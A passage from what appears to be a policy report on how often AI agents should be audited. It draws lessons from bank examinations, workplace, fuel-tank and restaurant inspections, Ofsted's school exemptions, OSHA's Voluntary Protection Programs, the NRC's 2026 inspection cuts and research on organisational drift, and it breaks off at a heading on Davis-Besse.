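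In 1986 the national regulator sent 250 staff to the region for six weeks. They carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district did in all of 1985, and enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent over the previous year. Anyone who judged the thrifts by enforcement actions alone would have thought them safer in 1985, when there were far fewer examinations.

Supervision nearly collapsed in this case, whereas the retailer would still have an audit every year. The thrifts had also just gained permission to make riskier kinds of loans, and deposit insurance gave their depositors little reason to watch them. The episode shows how much damage nearly ending inspections can do when an industry has new ways to take risks. It is weaker evidence about the effects of moderately longer intervals between inspections for organizations with good records.

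### How long an old rating stays useful

*How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez, 1999) describes a study in which Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez measured how long a bank's rating stays useful. Using ratings from 1989 to 1995, they predicted each bank's current rating first from its recent accounts alone, and then from those accounts plus its previous rating and the time since that rating. The old rating still carried useful information as long as adding it improved the predictions.

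On average, an old rating remained useful for 6 to 12 quarters, or one and a half to three years. It remained useful for 6 or 7 quarters in 1990 and 1991, when the banking industry was under stress, and for 10 to 12 in the calmer years that followed. For banks rated 3 or worse, it remained useful for only 3 to 6 quarters, whatever the state of the industry.

These figures support longer intervals for good performers, since a strong bank's rating stayed useful for about twice as long as a weak bank's. But they are upper limits on how long an old rating added anything. In a period of stress, even a strong bank's rating would have almost no value left after an 18-month interval (six quarters). Lopez concluded that yearly examinations were reasonable. He also noted that some agencies had cut examinations from yearly to every two years in the early to mid-1980s to save on staff, then increased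 them again when problems grew later in the decade.

Ratings from later decades also become less informative as they age. Correia and colleagues found that almost no banks rated 1 or 2 failed within three years, compared with 6 per cent of banks rated 4 and 30 per cent of banks rated 5. Yet among banks that did fail, about half the ratings from their last five years were a 1 or a 2. So many banks have good ratings that even a tiny failure rate among them produces a fair number of failures. They also found that ratings predicted failure very well a year ahead, but that simple financial measures did better over longer periods. Silicon Valley Bank had a rating of 2 when it failed in March 2023.

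Hirtle and Lopez measured how much an old rating adds to up-to-date accounts, so their results depend on how good those accounts are. If the retailer's auditor can see last week's test results, last year's will add little. But good monitoring may not be able to replace most audits, since the monitoring data may be accurate partly because auditors check it.

Banks later revised at least one item in almost 30 per cent of their quarterly reports from 2007 to 2023. Revisions were more common after examinations by federal agencies than after those by state agencies, which are usually more lenient. This was true even among banks that alternated between the two. Because the alternation was planned in advance, Correia and colleagues conclude that the examiners caused at least some of the revisions.

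The corrections were largest at banks close to failing. In a quarter following an examination, a bank within a year of failing had a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported capital downwards and only a 2 per cent chance of revising it upwards. A regulator that replaced visits with quarterly reports would therefore rely on figures that become less accurate without the visits. The retailer's reports on its agent could have the same weakness if the retailer chooses which conversations to count as errors.

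### Where longer gaps did less harm

Workplace inspections give the retailer better evidence for its request. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) analysed 549,398 inspections of US manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The number of violations fell by 28 to 48 per cent from a plant's first inspection to its second, and much more slowly after that. Violations increased with the time since the last inspection, but only by a total of about 15 per cent over five years.

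If inspectors found ten violations on their first visit to a factory, then on these figures they would find five to seven on a second visit soon afterwards, or six to eight if they waited another five years. Because most of the improvement would last, Ko and colleagues suggest that OSHA should give first inspections priority over repeat ones and should probably lengthen the two-year minimum between planned inspections.

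If AI audits work the same way, a scarce auditor would do more good by visiting a company that has never been audited than by visiting the retailer a fifth time. This argument for relaxing oversight requires only that first audits find much more than later ones and that the improvements last, so it applies even if the retailer is not especially mature.

Fuel tanks are a less encouraging case. Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into groundwater, and before 2005 many US states inspected them every four years or less often. A law passed that year required an inspection at least every three years. Sullivan and Kafle (2020), in *The Energy Policy Act of 2005*, used records from about 7,700 sites in Arkansas and Louisiana to estimate how the time since the last inspection affected a site's chance of a violation. They adjusted for the possibility that inspectors had chosen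 riskier sites. For a typical site, inspecting every three years instead of every six cut that chance from 49 to 38 per cent in Louisiana and from 64 to 48 per cent in Arkansas.

Sullivan and Kafle, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also separated sites by the result of their last inspection:

| State | Last inspection | Chance of a violation after 3 years | Chance of a violation after 6 years |
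|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | No violation | 31% | 44% |
| Louisiana | Violation | 47% | 56% |
| Arkansas | No violation | 37% | 54% |
| Arkansas | Violation | 55% | 70% |

A good record predicted better compliance, but there is no sign that it made a long wait between inspections less harmful. With a longer wait, the chance of a violation rose by 13 percentage points in Louisiana and 17 in Arkansas at sites that had passed, and by 9 and 15 points at sites that had failed. The differences between the two groups are too uncertain to show that longer waits do more harm at good sites.

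Whether this favours relaxing inspections depends on the inspectors' aim. A site that had passed and then waited six years for its next inspection was about as likely to have a violation as one that had failed and waited three, so good sites could reasonably wait twice as long if the aim is for every site to carry a similar risk. But if the aim is to prevent as many violations as possible, shortening the interval at a good site helps at least as much as shortening it at a bad one. The retailer's auditor has to choose between the same two aims.

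The estimates have weaknesses. The average time since the last inspection in the Arkansas data was only about two and a half years, so the six-year figures for that state depend heavily on the statistical model. The estimates also measure violations rather than leaks. The yearly share of sites with a confirmed leak showed no clear trend in either state, although in Louisiana a site that had passed its last inspection was less likely to leak.

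Other research that Sullivan and Kafle review mostly supports more frequent inspection. Pennsylvania gas wells had lower odds of a violation when inspectors visited more often. In a 2008 study, Alberini and colleagues found that US seafood plants expecting more inspections complied better with sanitation rules, but not with the newer rules on planning for food hazards.

### How warning affects the results

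All these studies count what inspectors find on the day of a visit, when compliance may be better than on other days. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, measured this difference in Los Angeles County, where several restaurants or food counters often share one building. Health inspectors arrive unannounced, but when they visit several kitchens in a building on the same day, staff in the later ones may hear that an inspector is there.

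Makofske compared different inspections of the same business, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 kitchens and other food businesses between October 2015 and March 2018. When a business was the only one in its building inspected that day, inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious kind. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because on days with several inspections the first business has no warning either. However, inspectors may also look less closely when they have several kitchens to inspect in a day, which would explain some of the difference.

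In this case the warning could have been an hour or less. Louisiana and Arkansas usually gave tank owners about a week's notice, and bank examiners arrange their visits even further ahead. If the retailer knew the dates of all four audits in advance, its clean results may overstate how well it does in an ordinary week.

Los Angeles County inspects each food business one to three times a year, depending on how risky its type of food is, not on its past results. The county inspects a sushi restaurant more often than a shop selling packaged snacks, even if the restaurant has a clean record. An AI auditor could similarly set the interval between inspections by how much money an agent can move or how much private data it can read.

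### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because some settings can change faster than others. A lender can take on many new risky loans within months, as the unsupervised thrifts did, while a guard that a factory fits to a machine after an inspection usually stays there for years. Fuel tanks fall in between, because the equipment lasts but staff have to keep testing it and recording the results. Organizations also differ in how much they gain from relaxing their precautions. A bank can profit from risky loans while times are good, but a factory that has already paid for a guard gains less by removing it.

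The researchers also studied very different intervals. Rezende and Wu compared banks examined roughly every 13 months with banks examined about every 17 months. Sullivan and Kafle compared intervals of three and six years, and Ko and colleagues looked at gaps of up to five years. None of these studies can show whether an auditor should come every month or every quarter.

The results also depend on what researchers count. Ko and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent combines minor and serious violations. In Los Angeles, surprise had about twice as large an effect on the most serious violations as on the total, so a small change in the total can hide a larger change in serious violations. Bank failures are also hard to interpret, because closing a bank is partly the regulator's decision. Correia and colleagues found that banks whose turn for a stricter federal examiner happened to come early in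 the 2008 financial crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4 per cent of all banks failed. Those failures cost the insurance fund less, probably in part because regulators closed the banks sooner. Strict oversight can therefore increase the number of recorded failures while reducing the harm they do.

The way inspectors choose whom to visit can also distort the results. Ko and colleagues adjusted for industry, plant size, year and type of inspection. But if OSHA waited longest to return to plants that its inspectors already thought safe, the rise in violations over time would look smaller than it really was. This distortion can be serious. When Rezende and Wu made an ordinary comparison of the same banks, they found almost no effect of the examination interval on bad loans, and the effect appeared only when they used the size limit. Their study and the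 thrift study are therefore better evidence about cause and effect than the workplace study, even though it covers far more inspections.

### Which settings are most like AI agents

Audit findings about an agent go out of date at different rates, so no single audit frequency suits all of them. Suppose the retailer's payment software blocks any refund above $200, whatever the agent decides. Like the guard on a factory machine, the block will probably keep working after an auditor has confirmed that it works, until someone changes the software. A yearly check may be enough if the retailer must report any change.

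The retailer's routines are more like those at a petrol station. Staff have to keep reading logs, reviewing large refunds and following up complaints, and they may do less of this as time passes since the last audit. Nothing in the fuel-tank results suggests that a good record protects against this. The restaurant results also strengthen the case for some unannounced checks.

The agent's behaviour is most like a bank's loan book during a crisis, but it can change faster. A strong bank's rating stayed useful for at least six quarters partly because many of the same loans and managers remained. In six quarters, a developer that updates its model monthly would change the retailer's agent 18 times. Test results for the agent will probably become outdated much sooner than a bank rating does, though how much sooner depends on how different each new version is. A retailer with a record as good as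 a top-rated bank's could reasonably ask for less frequent reviews of its management, but the bank studies do not support the same interval for tests of its agent.

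## Programmes that inspected top-rated organisations less

The rule for well-rated US banks adds six months to the wait between examinations. Other regulators have gone further. England stopped routine inspections of its top-rated schools, and the US workplace regulator did the same for worksites with approved safety programmes. In March 2026 the US nuclear regulator cut inspections at every reactor because the industry's record had improved. All of them kept some other checks, so the retailer's auditor can learn from how well those checks worked.

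### Outstanding schools in England

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, used to grade each school as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. From 2012 until November 2020, the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection to reduce the burden on them and give them more freedom.

While the exemption lasted, Ofsted screened the exempt schools repeatedly, using complaints and data on results, staffing and each school's circumstances. It could inspect a school if the screening raised concerns or if the school changed significantly, for example by taking on another age group. It inspected 11 per cent of the exempt schools in the 2018/19 school year, according to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022). In this report's terms for AI agents, these schools had monitoring and event triggers but no regular audit.

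Schools could keep the exemption through some large changes. Many schools left local-authority control during these years and became academies, which were legally new schools, but government policy let them inherit the exemptions of the schools they replaced. A bank, by contrast, loses its longer interval for a year after a change of control. The retailer would be like these academies if it moved its agent to a different model and kept the yearly audits the old agent had earned.

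About 3,900 schools were rated outstanding when the exemption began. By the time it ended, about 1,900 had lost the grade, usually because the screening led to an inspection, and 570 had kept it after an inspection. The other 1,400 had kept it without being inspected.

Normal inspections resumed in September 2021. Over the next school year, Ofsted gave full graded inspections to 371 previously exempt schools, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Of these schools, 17 per cent remained outstanding, 62 per cent fell to good and 21 per cent fell further. Ofsted had screened them many times without finding enough cause for concern to send an inspector.

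If the screening had worked well, inspectors should have found many more problems at the schools it flagged than at the schools it passed. The results were actually quite similar:

| Result | Inspections during the exemption, after a concern or major change | Graded inspections in 2021/22 of schools that had passed the screening |
|---|---|---|
| Remained outstanding | 29% | 17% |
| Fell to good | 51% | 62% |
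| Fell to requires improvement or inadequate | 20% | 21% |

This comparison is rough because Ofsted changed its inspection standard in 2019, and some of the earlier inspections followed a school's expansion rather than a sign of trouble. The figures provide no evidence that the screening could distinguish weak schools from strong ones, though they don't prove it was useless.

### What the school results cannot show

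The 2021/22 results probably make the exempt schools look worse than they were as a group, because Ofsted started with those that had waited longest. Schools inspected since September 2015 usually had an ungraded inspection instead, which can raise concerns but can't change the grade. Inspectors had concerns at 59 per cent of the 130 schools they visited this way, which is still a lot but less than the 83 per cent of long-uninspected schools that lost their grade. The two kinds of inspection are not equivalent, however.

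Inspection standards had also changed. Ofsted had not inspected 82 per cent of the exempt schools under either of its two latest frameworks, and the newest one puts more weight on the curriculum. About a fifth of the schools had their last graded inspection in a lighter format that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. A school could therefore lose its grade without getting any worse, and anyone relying on the old grade would be misled. The same would be true of an agent that passed last year's security tests but failed this year's because testers had learned new attacks.

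Ofsted also had no control group of outstanding primary and secondary schools that it kept inspecting as usual, so nobody can say how many would have lost the grade without the exemption. Some certainly would have, because schools that earn a top grade partly through a lucky inspection tend to do worse the next time (regression to the mean). The exemption may have made schools decline, or it may only have delayed the discovery of declines that would have happened anyway.

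In a later year, the last before the government scrapped overall grades, about 40 per cent of the previously exempt schools that Ofsted inspected kept the top grade. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports several explanations. John Jerrim, an education researcher, pointed to the order of inspections, since the schools inspected later had shorter gaps since their previous inspection. Others thought that inspectors had become more lenient after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death, that the pandemic had hurt the schools inspected first, or that schools had learned what the new framework rewarded. Ofsted found no clear reason. If the order of inspections explains most of the improvement, it is evidence that shorter gaps do less harm, though most of the schools inspected that year still lost the grade.

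The results on the most serious risks were more reassuring. Inspectors judged child protection effective at 97 per cent of the 371 schools, and most of the lost grades reflected weaker teaching and leadership. A regulator concerned only with preventing grave harm might therefore tolerate the exemption. The risk would not be tolerable if the regulator used the grade to choose whom to inspect, because on one important measure the grade was no longer a sign of a better school. Among the secondary schools in the group, 21 per cent required improvement or were inadequate, compared with 20 per cent of all secondary schools at their latest inspection. For primary schools the figures were 21 and 10 per cent. Ofsted warns that these are not like-for-like comparisons, again because it chose the schools that had waited longest.

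### Worksites in the Voluntary Protection Programs

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. Worksites that join are exempt from routine inspections. To qualify, a site needs injury and illness rates below its industry's average and a working safety system that covers management, hazard analysis, hazard control and training. Three to five reviewers spend about four days at the site checking injury records, interviewing staff and walking through the buildings, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

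On paper, OSHA keeps more checks on these sites than Ofsted kept on exempt schools. It returns to sites in the top tier, called Star, every three to five years. Each site also assesses itself and reports its injury rates every year. OSHA can send an inspector at any time after a death, serious injury or complaint.

A death at a member site brought an inspector but often had no effect on the site's exemption. GAO found 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's policy was to send enforcement inspectors after a death, then consider whether the site's safety system needed changes and whether the site should stay in the programme. The programme's files contained no record of that second step for any of the 30 sites. GAO learned from interviews and inspection records that 17 sites had stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three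 separate deaths. Five others went onto conditional status for a year, five withdrew, and three were still under investigation. One site was cited for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious, and kept its Star status.

High injury rates did not reliably end the exemption either. In 2007, 12 per cent of the sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's. One site reported 10.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, compared with an industry average of 2.4.

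The rates that sites reported were also unreliable. GAO compared reports from a random sample of sites with what OSHA's reviewers had noted for the same period, and found discrepancies at 35 per cent of the sites with data. One site reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. The retailer would have a similar motive to under-report wrong refunds if its yearly audits depended on a low count.

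Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported similar problems. Of 1,834 participants, 157 (9 per cent) had injury rates above their industry's average. Another 79 (4 per cent) had received citations for serious, wilful or repeated violations after a death, severe injury, complaint or referral. Fifty-five of those 79 stayed in the programme with no change in status.

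A site could have above-average rates for up to six years before OSHA removed it. OSHA used three years of data, or four for some small sites, to decide whether a site's rates were too high. The site then had two years to bring them down. Waiting makes statistical sense because a single bad year may mean little. At a site with 50 full-time workers, one extra injury in a year adds two points to the rate. But sites kept their exemption while OSHA waited. An auditor could instead inspect the retailer as soon as a rate looked high, and wait for more data before deciding on its status.

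OSHA also struggled to keep up with its scheduled reviews. Its national records showed 11 per cent of participants overdue for one. After it supplied missing information, 7 per cent were still overdue by at least six months. It tracked the programme in at least 11 databases, which gave different counts of member sites. Membership had more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, while headquarters gave regional offices targets for new sites. An exemption saves a regulator time only if reviewing members takes less work than inspecting them. When reviews fall behind, members stay exempt without review for longer than intended.

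### Evidence in the programme's favour

OSHA told the inspector general that the vast majority of members had exemplary safety systems, and that a site with above-average injury rates was not necessarily failing to protect its workers. For years it also said that the average member's injury and illness rates were about half its industry's average. The inspector general compared the data behind this figure with 63 of OSHA's site reports and found that the rates differed by at least 50 per cent in 38 of them. The inspector general's staff chose the reports by judgement, so this share may not be typical, but the true average is uncertain.

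Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, and member sites reported relatively few. GAO's figures imply that these sites employed about 520,000 people in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008. In that workforce, 32 deaths come to roughly one a year for every 100,000 workers, compared with a national rate of four or five in 2007. This comparison probably favours the programme, because many deaths at work happen on roads, farms and small building sites, few of which are members. GAO also warned that OSHA's list of deaths might be incomplete. Still, a difference this large suggests that member sites really were safer than the average workplace.

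Some employees told GAO that the programme had improved cooperation between workers, managers and OSHA, and that at one site it had resolved several hazards workers had complained about for years.

None of this shows whether the exemption made sites safer or less safe. Sites had to have low injury rates to join, so they would have compared well with other workplaces even if the programme had no effect. OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the programme. It commissioned a study from Gallup, but only 34 per cent of the sites completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and GAO judged the findings unreliable.

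The two audits are much stronger evidence about how OSHA ran the programme than about whether the idea is sound. They found that most members met the standard and that OSHA was slow to act on those that did not. For the retailer, the rules for losing a longer interval are therefore as important as the rules for earning one.

### Fewer inspections for every US reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has inspected commercial reactors under its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. On 25 March 2026, its commissioners approved a large reduction in baseline inspections, the minimum that every plant receives. Together with changes from 2025 and a separate overhaul of security inspections, this would cut baseline hours by 38 per cent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Annual hours at a typical site with two reactors would fall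 from 2,018 to 1,245.

Schools and worksites earned their exemptions individually, but the NRC has relaxed minimum inspection requirements for all plants because the industry as a whole has improved. Plants with mediocre records therefore benefit too, although those with significant problems still get extra inspections. The AI equivalent would be to audit every retailer less often because retailers' agents had caused fewer incidents on average.

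King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, set out the case. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, compared recent years with the early years of the process:

- Accident precursors, events that bring a plant measurably closer to an accident, fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years.
- Reactor scrams, or rapid shutdowns, have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the first five years.
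- Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance have averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014, partly because the NRC changed some security thresholds.

Inspection hours, by contrast, had fallen by only about 7 per cent since 2000. NRC staff also looked for inspection procedures that took many hours but turned up little. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...* describes a video for staff in which the NRC official Jeremy Groom called the plants' programmes for security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "fairly mature" and said that inspecting them yielded few findings. The agency was also responding to a 2024 law that required it to make its oversight more efficient and a 2025 presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens.

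King acknowledged that no exact formula connects plants' performance to the inspection hours they need. As a rough check, the square-root rule for the best audit interval implies that if failures fall by 60 per cent, inspections should become about 37 per cent less frequent, which is close to the NRC's figure. But the rule assumes that the failure rate will stay low when inspectors come less often, which the critics dispute.

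The square-root rule offers less support for the changes to engineering inspections, which look for hidden faults in a plant's design and safety equipment. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. The staff proposed replacing them with a single 175-hour inspection every year. Herrera (2026) recorded in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners accepted the new inspection but ordered it only every three years. Obadina and Siwy calculated in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that this averages about 58 hours a year. That is 79 per cent less than under the old programme. If hours are a fair stand-in for frequency, the rule would justify a cut that large only if hidden engineering faults had become about 96 per cent rarer.

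The commissioners were more cautious about cutting the inspection of how each plant finds and fixes its own problems. The staff had proposed to drop it as a regular team inspection because it had produced none of the more significant findings in ten years. The commissioners kept it, but moved it from every two years to every three, cut the team from four people to two, and narrowed its scope. With these two decisions, the overall cut would be nearer 42 per cent than the published 38, based on the staff's figures.

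### What stays in place at reactors

The NRC's main fallback is its resident inspectors. It will keep at least two at every current plant, where they observe operations daily and can respond quickly to problems. Inspectors will still follow up individual events and cover every area in the original programme, though with smaller samples in some. Plants must still correct every violation, including those too minor for the NRC to document. The agency can also restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

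Resident inspectors will take over some work from visiting specialists, including parts of the engineering, security and emergency inspections. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved most of the changes but worried about this extra load, noting that residents cover a very wide range of subjects and rely on specialists for technical support. Staffing may make the extra work harder to handle. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of their intended staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

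### The critics' case

Some of the most detailed criticism came from commissioners who voted for most of the package. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued that individual plants can develop serious problems even in a mature industry, and cited the damaged reactor vessel head found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. The industry-wide average can improve while one plant deteriorates enough to cause an accident.

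Crowell also called the history of inspection hours somewhat misleading. Hours rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling back, rather than staying roughly level after 2000. Part of the improvement in safety therefore happened while inspectors were doing more. This doesn't prove that inspections caused the improvement, since King also credits better maintenance and new equipment, which will continue to help however often inspectors come. But some of the gain may depend on the inspections that the NRC is now cutting, and the trend figures don't show how much.

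Marzano questioned whether findings are a good measure of an inspection's value. Most engineering findings are minor because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing but still works, and backup systems may be needed only in a rare emergency. The same argument applies to testing an AI agent against attacks. A year of tests that find only small weaknesses may have been well worth the money if the agent could be tricked into sending large sums.

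Both commissioners wanted engineering inspections to stay annual until the NRC had reviewed how well the new version worked. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver proposed a compromise in which the new inspection would run for two years before moving to a three-year interval. The Commission adopted the three-year interval without waiting. It also suspended a planned review of the effects of the previous engineering programme, which began in 2023, and the NRC is replacing that programme before completing the review.

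The changes to security drills raise a different objection, about who designs the test. Every three years, the NRC stages mock attacks on each plant to test its guards. NRC staff proposed letting plants write the attack scenario, subject to the agency's approval, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners approved the staff's security proposals in April. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the decision phases out an independent, agency-led programme in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). This is a little like letting the retailer write the fraudulent refund claims that will test its own agent. An auditor who had to approve the claims would reject a test that was too easy, but might not notice which weaknesses the retailer had chosen not to test.

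The critics do not generally predict disaster. One NRC employee told Nilsen that the inspection cuts were unlikely to cause another major accident but could lead inspectors to miss things. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said that reducing inspections was not wrong in itself, provided the agency evaluated the results.

### Why the results at reactors will be hard to read

Nobody yet knows how the cuts will affect safety. The law firm Morgan Lewis expected the changes to start with the next inspection cycle (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The NRC plans to finish its main review in December 2028.

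Even then, a fall in recorded findings would prove little. The NRC is also raising the threshold for documenting a problem, generally to cases where it had some actual effect on safety or security. Fewer inspections and a higher threshold will both reduce findings, even if the plants become no safer. For example, minor findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspectors' work, and rose again from 2021. Scrams and accident precursors are better measures because they depend less on how hard inspectors look, but they are rarer, so a real change could take years to show.

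Crowell therefore asked staff to specify by the end of 2026 which indicators would show that the changes had harmed oversight. Two senior members of Congress similarly asked, in a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), what circumstances or levels of performance would lead the NRC to restore requirements it had removed. The retailer's auditor could write down such a condition before lengthening the interval between audits, for example that two failed retests in a year would bring back quarterly audits.

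### Risk screening, self-reporting and resident inspectors compared

The three programmes relied on different sources of information to replace routine inspections:

| Programme | Main check between inspections | Who supplies the information | What is known about its performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding schools | Risk screening of data and complaints | Schools, official statistics and the public | Repeatedly passed schools that later lost the top grade |
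| Voluntary Protection Programs | Annual self-reports, with a review every three to five years | The worksite | Reported rates often differed from reviewers' figures, and some reviews were late |
| Nuclear reactors | At least two resident inspectors at each plant | The regulator's own staff | No results yet under the reduced programme |

Risk screening is inexpensive and can cover every organization, but it misses whatever the data do not measure. If the retailer's auditor relied on complaints, it would hear from customers who were wrongly refused a refund, but probably not from those who received money they weren't owed. The agent could therefore lose a great deal of money without triggering an audit.

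Self-reports can include details that outsiders can't see, such as near misses and their causes. But they are a weak basis for exempting an organization from inspection, because the organization benefits from reporting good numbers. OSHA's reviewers found many of the errors only by checking on site, so self-reporting works best alongside some independent inspection.

Resident inspectors avoid much of this problem because they see the work for themselves. But they may become too used to one plant, and Crowell wanted inspectors from elsewhere to keep judging how each plant handles its own problems. Resident inspectors are also expensive. The NRC can afford them because the United States has only about 95 reactors, and a regulator could perhaps do the same at the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. It could not station two people at every retailer with a customer-service agent.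 The closest affordable substitute would be to give auditors constant access to the agent's logs and let them run their own unannounced tests, but none of these programmes shows how well that would work.

Any check that replaces routine audits must be able to end the longer interval quickly. In May 2013 OSHA adopted a rule that when a death or catastrophe leads to an inspection, the site's status changes to inactive within ten days. Officials no longer have to decide whether a site looks bad enough to lose its standing while they investigate. A similar rule would automatically return the retailer to quarterly audits after a serious incident, until an auditor had found the cause and confirmed the repair.

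## How safety practice weakens in organisations with good records

OSHA's 2013 rule suspends a worksite's exemption only after a death or catastrophe. Safety practice can weaken for years before that, while ratings stay high and nobody gets hurt. If this is common among organizations with good records, the retailer's four clean audits are weaker evidence about next year than they seem.

### Pressure to save money and effort

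Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of industrial research in Denmark to explain how ordinary work can move towards an accident without anyone deciding to take a big risk. He described work as limited by financial failure, by the workload staff will accept, and by the point at which the work stops being safe. Rules leave many details open, so people constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers encourage the variations that save money, and staff keep the ones that save effort. Both pressures move work away from financial failure and overload, and so towards the limit of safety.

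At the retailer, the supervisor who approves large refunds might begin by skimming claims from long-standing customers. The queue gets shorter, nobody complains, and soon the supervisor is skimming every claim.

Several layers of protection can hide this drift. Breaking a rule in one layer usually has no visible effect, because the other layers still work. How far one person can safely cut back then depends on what others have already cut, which that person often can't see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company made separate decisions about passenger numbers, timetables, docking and crew working patterns. Each was trying to run an efficient operation, and none could see how the decisions combined.

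Rasmussen argued that a safety campaign pushes people back from the limit only while it lasts, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. He thought a wider safety margin might not help either, since people adapt and use it up. He preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. The retailer could do this by showing the supervisor every week how many wrong refunds got through.

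Rasmussen based his account of drift largely on accident reports and field studies. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned it into a computer simulation, in which the organization drifted much as he had described. This makes the explanation more coherent, but the modellers built the pressures toward drift into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence that real organizations drift.

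### How warning signs become normal

People may also study a warning and decide that the risk is acceptable. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had seen damage to these seals for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to reconstruct how the agency had dealt with the damage.

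Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence that NASA repeated from one launch to the next. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger, then analysed it and formally classed it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, their decision to accept the damage became a precedent for later decisions, and over time they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

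A retailer could gradually loosen its standard for an AI agent that issues refunds. Suppose it reviews the rate of wrong refunds each month and accepts any rate up to 1.25 times the last one it accepted. A rate that started at 1 per cent could reach 3.8 per cent after six months (1.25⁶) without failing a review. Automated tests would not prevent this if the staff who run them can also change the pass mark. An auditor could prevent it by comparing each result with the standard in the original approval.

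A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan at first believed this too, but when she checked NASA's procedures, she found that the supposed violations complied with them. For example, managers had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 and then waived it before each later flight. Commission members took a waiver to mean ignoring the rule, but at NASA it was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its own procedures could have found the paperwork in order.

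The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. Some flights had damage and the next few had none, so a repair seemed to have worked. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category of seriousness as the boosters. Money also affected what got attention. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because losing a booster at sea was expensive, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

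NASA had several internal safety groups and a four-level review before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the engineers' doubts. External safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already judged it serious. More frequent inspections might therefore not have been enough unless the regulators also looked at the raw damage data.

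### Forgetting what an accident taught

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) argues that a serious error makes a firm focus more on safety and less on other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. In this account, the effect fades over time and the firm shifts its focus back to those other aims, which leads to the next serious error.

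They developed the theory from the Challenger and Columbia disasters. NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. The researchers then tested the theory on all the firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004, and the results supported it. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes such cycles as common to all industries, but the statistical test covered only drug firms.

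If the theory is right, a long time without a serious error may mean that a firm is careful, or that it has had time to forget the last one. An auditor who lengthens the interval between audits after every clean year would then check least often when the firm's memory of that error is weakest.

*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* simulates the same cycle. In the model, how long an organization takes to respond to one serious error affects how well it learns in later cycles. This result is not a measurement of real firms, but it suggests that an auditor could ask how quickly the retailer changed its practices after its last incident.

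Organizations can also lose knowledge by disbanding the team that holds it, even if the documents survive. This happened at both the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the agency that regulated it.

### Davis-Besse, a plant with good ratings

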